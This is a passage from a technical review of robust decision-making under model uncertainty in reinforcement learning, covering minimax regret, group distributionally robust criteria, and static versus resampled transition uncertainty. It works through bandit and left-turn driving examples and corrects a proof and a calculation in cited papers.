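$$\max_m R_m^{\pi}=\max_b L^{\pi}(b)=\max_b R^{\pi}(b)$$

for every policy. The adversary does no better by mixing environments than by choosing the one where the policy has most regret.

The three differ when the adversary moves first. If the adversary announces a single environment, the agent plays the best policy for it and has zero regret. If the adversary announces a belief and regret is measured against the Bayes-optimal policy, the agent plays that policy and again has zero regret. But an agent that must commit first has positive worst-case regret unless one policy is optimal in every environment. Without such a policy, the result of these two games depends on who moves first,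 so they have no minimax value.

The game with Bayesian regret does have a value when there are finitely many environments and the episode has a fixed length, because Bayesian regret is linear in the belief and the minimax theorem applies. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) uses the term minimum Bayesian regret for the lowest Bayesian regret that any policy can achieve under a given prior. Its largest value over all priors is the value of the game when the adversary moves first:

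$$\max_b\Big[\sum_m b(m)V_m^{*}-V^{*}(b)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is zero when the belief is certain, since an agent that already knows its environment gains nothing from being told what it is. It is largest where learning the environment would help most. An adversary judged by regret therefore looks for beliefs under which the agent can't tell what to do, instead of the bad environments it would look for if judged by reward.

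### The bandit and the left turn again

In the original bandit, the best action returns 22 in $m_0$ and 5 in $m_1$. Playing $a_0$ therefore has a regret of 5 in $m_1$, and playing $a_1$ has a regret of 17 in $m_0$. An agent that plays $a_0$ with probability $q$ has a regret of $17(1-q)$ in $m_0$ and $5q$ in $m_1$. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at $q=17/22\approx 0.77$.

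| Policy | Return in $m_0$ | Return in $m_1$ | Regret in $m_0$ | Regret in $m_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 22 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| $a_1$ | 5 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| $a_0$ with probability 0.77 | 18.14 | 1.14 | 3.86 | 3.86 |

When the adversary is unrestricted, the reward criterion selects $a_1$ because it guarantees a reward of 5, while minimax regret selects the mixture. The worst prior for regret is $b=5/22$, the kink where both actions have an expected return of 5.

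The car's best return is 2 against a cautious driver and 1 against an aggressive one. It minimises its maximum regret by edging forward half the time and waiting the other half, which gives a regret of 0.65 against either driver. If the nominal belief of 0.2 is right, its expected return is 1.15, compared with 1 for always waiting and 1.3 for the Bayes-optimal policy. So the car no longer blocks the road by waiting every time, even though the adversary is unrestricted.

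Regret is also unaffected by adding a constant to every reward in an environment. Adding 30 to both rewards in $m_1$ switched the maximin action in the previous section, but it also raises the best return there by 30, so every regret stays the same. Scale still matters, because doubling both rewards in $m_1$ doubles the regret of $a_0$ there and lowers the probability of playing $a_0$ from 0.77 to 0.63. Experts who supply environments must therefore still agree on a unit of reward, but they don't need to agree on a zero point.

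When the adversary has a limited radius, the ambiguity set may exclude certainty about any environment, and the choice between the two averaged regrets starts to matter. In the bandit with nominal belief 0.4 and radius 0.2, $b$ runs from 0.2 to 0.6, and the three objectives give three different policies:

| What the adversary tries to do | Probability of $a_0$ | Price of robustness | Lowest expected return in the set |
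|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the return | 0 | 3.80 | 5.00 |
| Raise the Bayesian regret | 0.77 | 0.86 | 4.54 |
| Raise the Bayes-optimal regret | 0.93 | 0.26 | 4.44 |

Bayes-optimal regret suits an agent that is unsure how common each environment is, because even someone who knew the true frequencies couldn't know the environment in a particular episode. It is harder to compute than Bayesian regret because it requires the Bayes-optimal return at each belief, while Bayesian regret requires only the best return in each environment. *Priors and uncertainty in reinforcement learning* (Jorge, 2023) gives this as the practical advantage of Bayesian regret.

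Androulakis and Dimitrakakis suggest another way to limit the adversary besides a radius, which is to admit only priors that agree with an observed average. Suppose records show that 30% of oncoming drivers speed up when the car edges forward. If 60% of aggressive drivers and 20% of cautious ones do so, the only prior that fits is $p=0.25$. With three or more types of driver, many priors fit, and the adversary may choose among them. For finitely many environments, the restriction is easy to state as one linear equation per statistic, but Androulakis and Dimitrakakis leave open how to solve the resulting problem at a useful size.

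### Computing a minimax-regret policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer two algorithms. The first is gradient descent-ascent. In each round it samples environments from the current prior, takes a small step in the policy to lower its Bayesian regret, then takes a small step in the prior to raise it. With finitely many environments, the gradient for the probability of environment $m$ is $R_m^{\pi}$, so the prior moves towards the environments where the current policy has the most regret. If a step produces numbers that are no longer probabilities, the algorithm replaces them with the nearest valid distribution. It returns a policy–prior pair drawn at random from those in the run.

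For a finite set of environments, the algorithm provably approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer reduce its worst-case regret appreciably. The proof requires a separate set of action probabilities for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The bound on the number of rounds contains a term proportional to $|A|^3T^{10}/\varepsilon^6$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $T$ is the length of the episode and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, so doubling the length multiplies that term by 1,024. A stationary point may also be worse than the best policy, so the theorem does not guarantee a minimax solution.

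The second algorithm, a cutting-plane method, searches for the worst prior by discarding parts of the belief space. It takes a belief $b_t$ near the centre of the remaining region, finds the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_t$ for it, and computes that policy's regret in each environment. Because a fixed policy's Bayesian regret is linear in the belief, these values determine the regret of $\pi_t$ at every other belief. Any belief $b$ with $L^{\pi_t}(b)<L^{\pi_t}(b_t)$ cannot be the worst prior, because by using $\pi_t$ at $b$ the agent would have less regret than the minimum achievable at $b_t$. The algorithm discards all such beliefs and repeats.

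In the bandit, this amounts to bisection. At $b=0.5$, the best action is $a_0$, whose regret $5(1-b)$ falls as $b$ increases, so bisection discards the upper half. At $b=0.25$, the best action is still $a_0$, so it discards everything above 0.25. At $b=0.125$, the best action is $a_1$, whose regret $17b$ falls as $b$ decreases, so it discards everything below 0.125. The interval converges to $5/22\approx 0.227$. With more environments, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability, and twenty such cuts leave less than 1/3000 of the original volume.

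The cutting-plane method needs a Bayes-optimal policy in every round, which restricts it to problems that have short episodes or are otherwise easy. An approximate planner is acceptable within limits. If its policies are always within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, the minimum Bayesian regret at the search's target prior is within $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible. The agent must still mix the policies that are optimal at that prior.

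### Worst-case priors and tests of the policies

Kleine Buening and colleagues first looked for worst-case priors in Bernoulli bandits, where each arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The agent's prior for each arm was a beta distribution, which has two parameters and covers the interval from 0 to 1. Beta(1, 1) is uniform, and smaller parameters put more weight near 0 and 1. They chose this problem because the Gittins index, a score for each arm computed from its own history, gives the Bayes-optimal policy for discounted rewards.

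With one arm's prior fixed and the other's varied, Bayesian regret was high when the two priors had about the same mean, and it seemed to peak when they were identical. When both priors varied, with a discount factor of 0.9, the worst case was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm. This prior gives the agent no reason to favour either arm and makes a large difference between them slightly more likely than a uniform prior does. If the parameters were close to zero, nearly every arm would give a reward either always or never, and a single pull would be almost enough to tell which. The worst prior seems to balance how much reward a wrong choice loses against how long the agent takes to discover the mistake. With more arms or a higher discount factor, the worst-case parameters increased, making reward probabilities near 0 or 1 less likely. A uniform prior is therefore not a reliable substitute for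 the worst case, even in this simple problem.

The second experiment used small environments with random transition probabilities. The agent started in the first state and earned 1 each time it took the first action in the last state, over five steps. With two environments, the worst prior was at a kink where two policies were both Bayes-optimal, and the minimax policy mixed them so that its regret was the same in both environments. Five larger tests each used 16 environments and a discount factor of 0.9. The minimax policy had a significantly lower worst-case regret than the policy that was optimal for a uniform prior. This mainly confirms that the computation works, because the minimax policy is the one that minimises worst-case regret.

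Jorge reports a more informative comparison of the same two kinds of policy, on priors between the uniform one and the worst one. The minimax policy had lower Bayesian regret on all of these priors except those very close to uniform. An agent would therefore need considerable confidence in a uniform prior to justify planning for it alone.

The last experiment had infinitely many environments, each with five states and two actions, and episodes of 1,000 steps. The priors were products of Dirichlet distributions, which assign probabilities to the possible transition probabilities for each state and action. Gradient descent-ascent trained a policy that depended on the history. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared it with one policy trained for the uniform prior and another trained for the approximate worst prior. They tested all three on six priors:

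- the uniform prior;
- the approximate worst prior;
- two priors between those two;
- a nearly uniform prior over deterministic environments;
- a prior that put all its probability on Chain, a standard test problem.

The minimax policy was the most robust across all six priors. The last two priors are the strongest evidence for this because they lie off the path between the uniform and worst priors. But neither the minimax theorem nor the convergence result covers this setting. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the game has a value with Dirichlet priors, and the algorithm may have missed worse priors than the one it found.

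### Objections to regret

Computing regret requires the best return in every environment, which the reward criterion doesn't use. These returns matter mainly when the adversary updates the prior. Eriksson (2023), in *Robustness During Learning, Interaction and Adaptation for Autonomous Driving*, shows that they drop out of the policy's gradient, because they don't depend on the policy, but remain in the prior's gradient. Estimating the prior's gradient requires separate simulations of the agent's policy and the optimal policy for each sampled environment. For a short list of small environments, this takes little extra computation, because solving each one separately is much easier than finding a Bayes-optimal policy for all of them. In larger problems, underestimating an environment's best return also underestimates the regret there, so the adversary may overlook that environment.

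Minimax regret is also easy to optimise incorrectly. Rigter approximates it for a set of candidate environments in which the agent can't learn as it acts. The method plans with options, which are short policies that the agent follows for several steps before choosing again. Longer options capture more of the dependence between uncertain parts of the environment but take more computation. An earlier version claimed the method was exact under certain assumptions, and Rigter later published a correction.

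*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) measures regret against a less demanding competitor. A model in this framework may be deliberately vague. For each action, it gives a convex set of probability distributions over observations, and the action's value is its expected reward under the worst of them. The algorithm's regret is its shortfall from the best such worst-case value. If its regret is low for every model in a class, its average reward is at least about as high as the best worst-case value of any of those models that is consistent with the true environment. In a repeated version of the bandit, the best worst-case value is only 5 under a vague model that allows both environments, but 22 under a precise model of $m_0$. An algorithm with low regret for both models would have an average reward approaching 22 if the environment were $m_0$. This approach builds caution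 into the models and still rewards learning, but it applies to an agent that has many rounds to learn.

A more basic objection is that minimax regret can depend on actions the agent never plays. Suppose the bandit has another action, $a_2$, that pays 20 in $m_1$ and loses 60 in $m_0$. The best return in $m_1$ rises from 5 to 20, so the regrets there become 20 for $a_0$ and 15 for $a_1$. The minimax-regret policy never plays $a_2$, but its probability of playing $a_0$ falls from 0.77 to 0.09. An agent that cannot randomise switches from $a_0$ to $a_1$. The returns of $a_0$ and $a_1$ have not changed, and under the reward criterion the agent plays $a_1$ with or without $a_2$.

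One can reply that $a_2$ shows how much was at stake in $m_1$, and that someone who will have to answer for missed opportunities should take this into account. This defence is reasonable when the available actions are fixed by the problem, but weaker when the designer chooses which policies to compare, because adding a reckless policy that happens to do very well in one environment can change how the agent behaves in all the others. The designer should at least check whether the same policy is still chosen when such reckless policies are left out.

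A policy with low regret can also have a poor worst-case return. The bandit's minimax-regret policy has an expected return of only 1.14 in $m_1$, where $a_1$ would have returned 5 for certain. The car that edges forward half the time has an expected return of 0.35 against an aggressive driver, while waiting returns 1. If a low return means a crash, having equal regret in both environments does little to make up for it.

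A minimum return can be added as a constraint. Requiring a return of at least 3 in each environment of the bandit limits the probability of $a_0$ to 0.4 and raises the maximum regret from 3.86 to 10.2. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention a related 1952 proposal by Hodges and Lehmann to optimise for a prior while bounding the largest risk. With a nominal belief of 0.4 and the same minimum of 3, that approach gives the same policy, whose expected return is 6.52. The constraint makes the trade-off explicit, but someone has to decide what return is tolerable.

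The case for regret is strongest when nobody knows which environments the agent will meet. A policy whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every environment has an expected return within $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's under every belief. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this to agents that learn the wrong goal because it coincided with the intended one during training. It argues that minimising the worst expected regret is necessary to prevent such failures under all shifts in the environments. If a policy has high regret in one environment, a shift that makes that environment common will expose the failure.

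A single policy may still have to compromise too much between environments. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers several policies at once and cites work on K-adaptability, a technique in which a planner prepares $K$ solutions and picks one after the uncertainty resolves. In the bandit, preparing both $a_0$ and $a_1$ would reduce the regret to zero if the agent learned which environment it was in before acting. If it had to choose without that information, its maximum regret would still be 3.86.

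## Perturbing groups of environments instead of single environments

Measuring regret can make a robust policy less cautious by changing the adversary's objective. Another way is to limit what the adversary can change. In Xu and colleagues' method, the adversary can change the probabilities of groups of environments but not the mix of environments within a group.

Suppose traffic surveys show two kinds of day at the intersection. On ordinary days 10% of oncoming drivers are aggressive, and on bad days 40% are. The car assigns a probability of one third to a bad day. Its overall probability of meeting an aggressive driver is $\tfrac23\times 0.1+\tfrac13\times 0.4=0.2$, the same as before.

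An adversary who can move the probability of an aggressive driver by 0.1 raises it to 0.3. If the adversary can instead move only the probability of a bad day by 0.1, the probability of an aggressive driver rises to just 0.23, because the share of aggressive drivers is only 0.3 higher on bad days than on other days. The guaranteed return of edging forward is then 1.24 instead of 1.1. The car switches from edging forward to waiting at a radius of 0.15 against the first adversary and 0.5 against the second.

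### Drawing a group and then an environment

Xu and colleagues call their model a hierarchical latent MDP. At the start of each episode, the model draws a group $z$ with probability $w(z)$, then draws an environment $m$ from that group with probability $\mu_z(m)$. The environment stays fixed until the episode ends. The agent observes neither $z$ nor $m$. An environment can belong to several groups, with a different weight in each.

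The agent holds a belief $g(z)$ over groups, which implies a belief over environments:

$$b(m)=\sum_z g(z)\,\mu_z(m).$$

Xu and colleagues point out that infinitely many hierarchical models can give the same probabilities over environments, so someone has to choose the groups.

They choose the groups by asking which parameters matter most for behaviour. In one test, an agent lands a simulated spacecraft whose left and right engine controls may be swapped and whose engine power may be 3 or 6. Grouping the environments by whether the controls are swapped makes two groups of two. In another test, a simulated running robot has one failed joint out of six and one of three torso masses. Grouping by the failed joint makes six groups of three. In both tests the groups do not overlap, and every environment in a group has the same weight. The simulator draws environments with exactly these weights,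 so the assumption about the mix inside each group is true.

The assumption becomes stronger once the agent starts to learn, because evidence about the group is usually also evidence about the environment within it. Suppose the car edges forward and the oncoming car speeds up. Aggressive drivers do this 60% of the time and cautious ones 20%, so the probability of a bad day rises from 0.33 to 0.43. If the car still uses the original shares of 40% and 10%, it calculates a 0.23 probability that this driver is aggressive. Applying Bayes' rule in full also updates the shares, to 67% on a bad day and 25% on an ordinary one, and gives 0.43. After edging forward, turning is better than waiting only if the probability that the driver is aggressive is below 0.25, so the car with fixed shares turns when it should wait.

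Xu and colleagues compute robust values with a step-by-step equation that keeps the original weights throughout the episode, so the equation has this problem whenever the agent could learn about environments within a group. Their comparison of robust criteria avoids the problem because the adversary perturbs the belief only once, and the return $V_m^{\pi}$ in each environment already reflects everything the policy learns there.

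### Four robust values

Let $\bar V_z^{\pi}=\sum_m\mu_z(m)V_m^{\pi}$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ in group $z$. Let $\hat g$ be the nominal belief over groups and $\hat b$ the belief over environments that it implies. Xu and colleagues compare four robust values of the same policy:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{GDR}}(\pi)&=\min_{g:\,\mathrm{TV}(g,\hat g)\le\rho}\;\sum_z g(z)\,\bar V_z^{\pi} &&\text{(worst belief over groups)}\\
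V_{\text{GR}}(\pi)&=\min_z\;\bar V_z^{\pi} &&\text{(worst group)}\\
V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)&=\min_{b:\,\mathrm{TV}(b,\hat b)\le\rho}\;\sum_m b(m)\,V_m^{\pi} &&\text{(worst belief over environments)}\\
V_{\text{R}}(\pi)&=\min_m\;V_m^{\pi} &&\text{(worst environment)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The abbreviations stand for group distributionally robust, group robust, distributionally robust and robust. For every policy,

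$$V_{\text{GDR}}\ge V_{\text{GR}}\ge V_{\text{R}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{GDR}}\ge V_{\text{DR}}.$$

The first two inequalities hold because an average cannot be lower than its lowest term. The GDR value is an average of group returns, so it is at least the return in the worst group. That group's return is an average over environments, so it is at least the return in the worst environment.

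The last inequality requires a comparison of the two ambiguity sets. Suppose the group adversary picks a belief $g$ within $\rho$ of $\hat g$, and let $b$ be the belief over environments that $g$ implies. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TV}(b,\hat b)&=\tfrac12\sum_m\Big|\sum_z\mu_z(m)\,\big(g(z)-\hat g(z)\big)\Big|\\
&\le\tfrac12\sum_z\big|g(z)-\hat g(z)\big|\sum_m\mu_z(m)\\
&=\mathrm{TV}(g,\hat g)\le\rho.
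\end{aligned}
$$

The inequality holds because increases and decreases can cancel when several groups contain the same environment, and the last line holds because the weights in each group sum to one. Averaging within groups therefore cannot increase the total variation distance. This means the environment adversary can choose any belief that the group adversary can produce, so it can push the return at least as low.

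The orderings also hold for the best values that any policy can achieve. The policy with the highest DR value has a GDR value at least as high, so the highest GDR value of any policy is at least as high as the highest DR value. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs.

The GR value can be higher or lower than the DR value. At radius 0.1 in the example with two kinds of day, edging forward has a GR value of 0.9 and a DR value of 1.1. At radius 0.3, the environment adversary can make half the drivers aggressive, which lowers the DR value to 0.7. The GR value stays at 0.9 because it does not depend on the radius.

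Xu and colleagues say that the worst-group criterion suits a policy that depends only on the current state, while the GDR criterion suits one that depends on the whole history. Their theorem, however, compares the same history-dependent policy under all four criteria. A policy can also raise its worst-group return by learning, just as the player in the card game raised her worst-case chance of winning by drawing more cards.

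### A definition under which the ordering can fail

The proof above measures both shifts in total variation. However, the distance Xu and colleagues write down appears to limit the change in each probability separately, and under such a limit the inequality between GDR and DR can fail.

Suppose there are two environments, A and B, and four groups with probability 0.25 each, two containing only A and two containing only B. With a radius of 0.1 on each probability, the group adversary can subtract 0.1 from each A group and add 0.1 to each B group. This lowers the probability of A by 0.2, twice the radius, from 0.5 to 0.3. The environment adversary can lower it only to 0.4. A policy that returns 10 in A and 0 in B therefore has a GDR value of 3 and a DR value of 4, the opposite of the claimed order. The group adversary's shift is 0.2 in total variation, so a total variation limit of 0.1 would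 rule it out.

This can happen with as few as four groups, but not with two or three, because the two distances are then equal. The groups must also overlap. If they don't, an environment's probability changes by the change in its group's probability times the environment's weight in the group, which cannot exceed the radius. The inequality therefore holds under either definition in the tests with the spacecraft and the running robot.

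The paper's proof mixes the two definitions. It assumes that the increases in the group probabilities add up to no more than the radius, which is a limit on total variation, and then concludes that no single environment's probability changes by more than the radius. The proof would be valid if the paper used total variation for groups and separate limits for environments, but the paper uses one definition for both. The version that Xu and colleagues published at AISTATS 2023 has the same definition and proof as the preprint. Using total variation at both levels, as in the derivation above, repairs the theorem without changing its intended result.

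The choice of definition also affects how strong the adversary is. The running-robot test has 18 environments, and the belief at the start of an episode is uniform. If each probability could change by up to 0.2, the environment adversary could put all the probability on just four environments, which is a total variation of 0.78. The group adversary could put it all on three of the six groups, which is a total variation of 0.5. If the total variation were limited to 0.2 instead, either adversary could move at most a fifth of the probability.

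### The bandit with groups

Xu and colleagues add groups to the earlier bandit, where $a_0$ gives a reward of 22 in $m_0$ and 0 in $m_1$, and $a_1$ always gives 5. The first group has a weight of 0.8 on $m_0$ and 0.2 on $m_1$, and the second contains only $m_1$. The agent assigns each group a probability of 0.5, so $m_0$ has a probability of 0.4, as in the version without groups.

Action $a_0$ has an expected reward of $0.8\times 22=17.6$ in the first group and 0 in the second. At radius 0.2, the group adversary lowers the probability of the first group from 0.5 to 0.3. This reduces the expected reward of $a_0$ to $0.3\times 17.6=5.28$, which is still more than the 5 from $a_1$.

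| Criterion | Adversary's choice against $a_0$ | Worst case of $a_0$ | Worst case of $a_1$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDR | First group has probability 0.3 | 5.28 | 5 | $a_0$ |
| GR | Second group | 0 | 5 | $a_1$ |
| DR | $m_0$ has probability 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 | $a_1$ |
| R | $m_1$ | 0 | 5 | $a_1$ |

The agent that guards against wrong group probabilities keeps playing $a_0$, so it gives up nothing if the nominal belief is right. Agents using the other three criteria play $a_1$ and give up 3.8 in that case. The GDR agent switches to $a_1$ at a radius of about 0.216, where $17.6\,(0.5-\rho)=5$, compared with 0.173 for the DR agent.

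Randomising does not help. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the agent plays $a_0$ with probability $p$, its GDR value at radius 0.2 is $5+0.28p$, which is highest at $p=1$. They also argue that comparing the two single actions is enough because some deterministic policy is optimal for each belief. That reason is not sufficient for a maximin problem, as in the bandit with a third action, but their conclusion holds here because of the calculation with $p$.

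The paper's calculation for the GR criterion contains a slip. For an agent that plays $a_0$ with probability $p$, it gives the expected reward in the second group as $5p$. Only $a_1$ gives a reward in that group, and the agent plays it with probability $1-p$, so the expected reward should be $5(1-p)$. The printed expression is highest at $p=1$, which would make $a_0$ the best action, but the paper concludes that $a_1$ is best.

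With the correct expression, the agent's expected reward is $5+12.6p$ in the first group and $5-5p$ in the second. The second is never higher, so the GR value is $5-5p$. It is highest at $p=0$, where the agent always plays $a_1$ and gets 5. The paper's conclusion is therefore right, even though its algebra does not support it. The published version by Xu and colleagues contains the same mistake.

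### Comparing adversaries at the same radius

The two adversaries in the bandit have the same radius but shift the environment probabilities by different amounts. When the group adversary moves 0.2 of the probability from the first group to the second, the probability of $m_0$ falls by $0.2\times 0.8=0.16$. An ungrouped adversary with a radius of 0.16 can lower the probability of $m_0$ from 0.4 to 0.24. The worst-case value of $a_0$ is then $0.24\times 22=5.28$, which equals the GDR value.

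If DR's radius is reduced from 0.2 to 0.16, every policy in the bandit has the same worst-case return under DR as under GDR with radius 0.2, because both adversaries can then choose any probability of $m_0$ from 0.24 to 0.56. An engineer could therefore get the same behaviour without groups. GDR's advantage over DR in this example comes entirely from giving both adversaries the same radius.

Xu and colleagues use equal radii to make the comparison reasonable, but they acknowledge that the two perturbations represent different kinds of error. That difference may justify using different radii. If only the group probabilities are uncertain, and they may be wrong by 0.2, the probability of $m_0$ can be wrong by at most 0.16. An ungrouped adversary with a radius of 0.2 then guards against errors that cannot happen. But if the environment probabilities were estimated directly and may be wrong by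 0.2, a group adversary with the same radius does not guard against some possible errors.

The choice of groups is therefore like an implicit choice of radius. All the groupings in the next table give $m_0$ a nominal probability of 0.4, so they would lead to the same decisions without an adversary.

| Weight of $m_0$ in the first group | Weight of $m_0$ in the second group | Belief in the first group | Change in the probability of $m_0$ at radius 0.2 | GDR value of $a_0$ |
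|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.40 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 5.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 7.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 8.80 |

In the first row each group is a single environment, so GDR and DR are the same and the agent plays $a_1$. In the other rows it plays $a_0$. In the last row the groups are identical, so the adversary cannot affect any policy's return by changing their probabilities. A designer could make the robust value look good by making the groups more alike.

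With two groups, the shift in the belief over environments equals the shift in the belief over groups times the total variation distance between the groups. With more groups, the shift over environments is at most the shift over groups times the largest distance between any two groups. Xu and colleagues say that the effect of grouping depends on the returns and on the rank of the matrix of weights $\mu_z(m)$. The distance between groups is more informative than the rank. The rank identifies the case where all groups are identical, but it is two for any two groups that differ, even if they are so similar that the adversary can barely change the belief over environments.

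With more than two environments, reducing the radius generally cannot reproduce the effect of grouping. Suppose there are four equally likely environments in two equally likely groups, and the agent chooses between actions $x$ and $y$. The table gives the returns and the robust values at radius 0.2.

| Action | First group, A | First group, B | Second group, C | Second group, D | Nominal return | GDR value | DR value |
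|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| $y$ | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The groups do not overlap, so a group shift of 0.2 is also an environment shift of 0.2 in total variation. The group adversary is weaker only because it must change A and B in the same proportion, and likewise C and D. This constraint doesn't weaken it against $x$, whose return depends only on the group. But it cannot change the expected return of $y$, which has the same average return in both groups. No single radius for the environment adversary would therefore match the group adversary's effect on both $x$ and $y$.

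The example also limits the conclusion Xu and colleagues draw from their theorem, that groups help produce less conservative policies. Under DR the agent plays $x$, which has the highest nominal return. Under GDR it plays $y$, which earns 1 less than $x$ if the agent's belief is right, so grouping makes the policy more conservative here.

This is consistent with the theorem, which orders the policies' robust values but not the amount of nominal return they give up. The best GDR value is 5 and the best DR value is 4, as the theorem requires. Grouping removes the uncertainty that lowered the robust value of $y$ but leaves the uncertainty that lowered that of $x$, so the action with the lower nominal return can come to look safer. In the bandit, by contrast, $a_1$ returns 5 everywhere, so grouping could help only $a_0$.

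### Wrong weights inside a group

The group adversary does not change the weights $\mu_z(m)$. In the bandit, suppose the true weights in the first group are 0.5 and 0.5, not 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward of $a_0$ in that group is then 11, and if the first group has a probability of 0.3, the worst case of $a_0$ is $0.3\times 11=3.3$. The agent chose $a_0$ because its worst case under the assumed weights was 5.28, but $a_1$ would have guaranteed 5.

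A much smaller error in the weight inside a group is enough to reverse the decision. With a weight of $\mu$ on $m_0$ in the first group, the worst case of $a_0$ is $0.3\times 22\mu=6.6\mu$, which is below 5 if $\mu$ is less than about 0.758. So the agent allows for an error of 0.2 in the group probabilities, but its choice depends on knowing the weight inside the group to within 0.042. This difference can be justified if the weights come from a large survey and the group probabilities are guesses, but it is hard to justify if both come from the same few episodes.

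One remedy is to let the adversary change both the group weights and the weights inside each group, with a separate radius for each. In the bandit, with a radius of 0.2 for the group weights and 0.1 for the weights inside each group, the worst case of $a_0$ is $0.3\times 0.7\times 22=4.62$, so the agent plays $a_1$. If the second radius is at most 0.042, the agent still plays $a_0$ and has a reliable guarantee.

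Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, use such a two-level set for image classifiers. They start from Group DRO, a training method that resembles the GR criterion because it minimises the error in the worst group. Group DRO assumes that the data within each group has the same distribution in training and in use. To test this assumption, they made the rarest group differ between training and use.

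In one test, the classifier had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Blond men make up only about 1% of the data. In the changed version, none of the blond men in the training images wore glasses, while all those in the test images did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on the original data and 59.8% on the changed data. The method of Jo and colleagues, which also allows for changes inside each group, reached 90.4% and 72.1%. Its average accuracy on the changed data was slightly lower, at 91.3% against 92.4% for Group DRO.

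The two-level method's advantage over Group DRO varied with the kind of change. When the rarest group in a set of coloured digits was rotated by 90 degrees at test time, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.1% to 65.9% with Group DRO and from 73.6% to 71.8% with the two-level method. In a bird-recognition test where the rarest group's training and test images showed different kinds of waterbird, Group DRO scored 91.7% and the two-level method 93.7%.

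These classifiers do not act over time or hold beliefs about hidden environments, so the numbers do not predict how much a reinforcement learner would lose. The change is also more severe than a wrong weight in the bandit, because the training data had no blond men with glasses. It is closer to giving an environment zero weight in a group and then encountering that environment. Jo and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance inside groups because, under a Kullback–Leibler limit, the adversary could only reweight training images, not add a blond man with glasses.

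Their rule for the inner radius would also make sense for groups of environments. They make the radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_z}$, where $n_z$ is the number of training examples in group $z$, so the adversary has more freedom in groups with little data. A group with 100 examples gets ten times the inner radius of one with 10,000. A single inner radius for all groups would be too small for the rare ones or needlessly large for the common ones.

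Scarce data can also be a reason to form groups. In *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one above, study how to learn one treatment policy from the records of several hospitals. Each hospital is an environment, and some have few patients. Their method's error bound depends on the hospital with the fewest records, so one small hospital can weaken the guarantee for all of them.

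They therefore pool hospitals into clusters chosen in advance and estimate one model for each cluster. The policy must still do well in every original hospital, so the objective does not replace hospitals by cluster averages. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on the policy's shortfall from the best robust value has the form

$$\frac{d^2H^2}{\sqrt{N_{\min}}}+C\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Delta_h,$$

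where $d$ is the number of features that describe a patient and treatment, $H$ is the number of decisions, and $N_{\min}$ is the number of patient histories in the smallest cluster. The term $\Delta_h$ measures how much hospitals in the same cluster can differ at decision $h$, and $C$ depends on how well the data cover the relevant treatments.

Pooling a hospital that has 100 histories with a similar one that has 900 divides the first term by about 3.2, provided that every other cluster has at least 1,000. The second term is zero if the hospitals in each cluster are identical and grows as they differ. In the model with fixed weights inside groups, the robust value does not reflect errors in those weights, so the agent cannot tell from it that its guarantee has become unreliable. Xu, Xia and colleagues explicitly account for the error from a poor grouping, but their clusters are fixed in advance,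 so someone must still decide which hospitals are similar enough to pool.

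## Perturbing mixture weights inside the transition model

In the examples so far, each episode uses a single environment, drawn at the start. Mixture weights can also appear inside the transition model, where they combine several basis models at every step. Like an environment, a basis model assigns a probability to every next state, but each draw from the mixture applies for only one step.

The two constructions can require different behaviour even when their one-step averages are identical. If one environment persists, the agent's past observations are evidence about what will happen next, but if the environment is redrawn at each step, the agent has no persistent environment to identify.

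### One draw per episode or one per step

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, call uncertain transition probabilities static if they are drawn once and kept throughout, and resampled if they are drawn independently at every step. In the left-turn example, heavy traffic gives the resampled case. The car watches one driver while edging forward, but that driver has gone by the time it turns. The next driver is aggressive with probability 0.2, whatever the last one did.

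| Policy | Same driver at both steps | New driver at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Turn at once | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wait | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Edge forward, then turn unless the other car speeds up | 1.3 | 1.04 |

In both versions, the other car speeds up 28% of the time, and a car that turns without using this observation meets an aggressive driver 20% of the time. Edging forward is best when the driver stays the same, but when the driver changes, the observation is useless and the car should turn at once.

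The values can differ even when the agent has no decisions to make. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process gives a reward of 1 at each step and continues with probability $X$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, the expected return is $2\ln 2\approx 1.386$ if $X$ is drawn once and $4/3\approx 1.333$ if it is redrawn at every step. The probability of continuing twice is $\mathbb{E}[X^2]=1/3$ in the first case and $(1/2)^2=1/4$ in the second.

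This is why ordinary value iteration fails for a persistent environment. Putting the correct value of 1.386 into the one-step equation with averaged probabilities gives 1.347. Maximising the average return over several models is NP-hard when one model persists, but dynamic programming solves the problem efficiently when the model is resampled.

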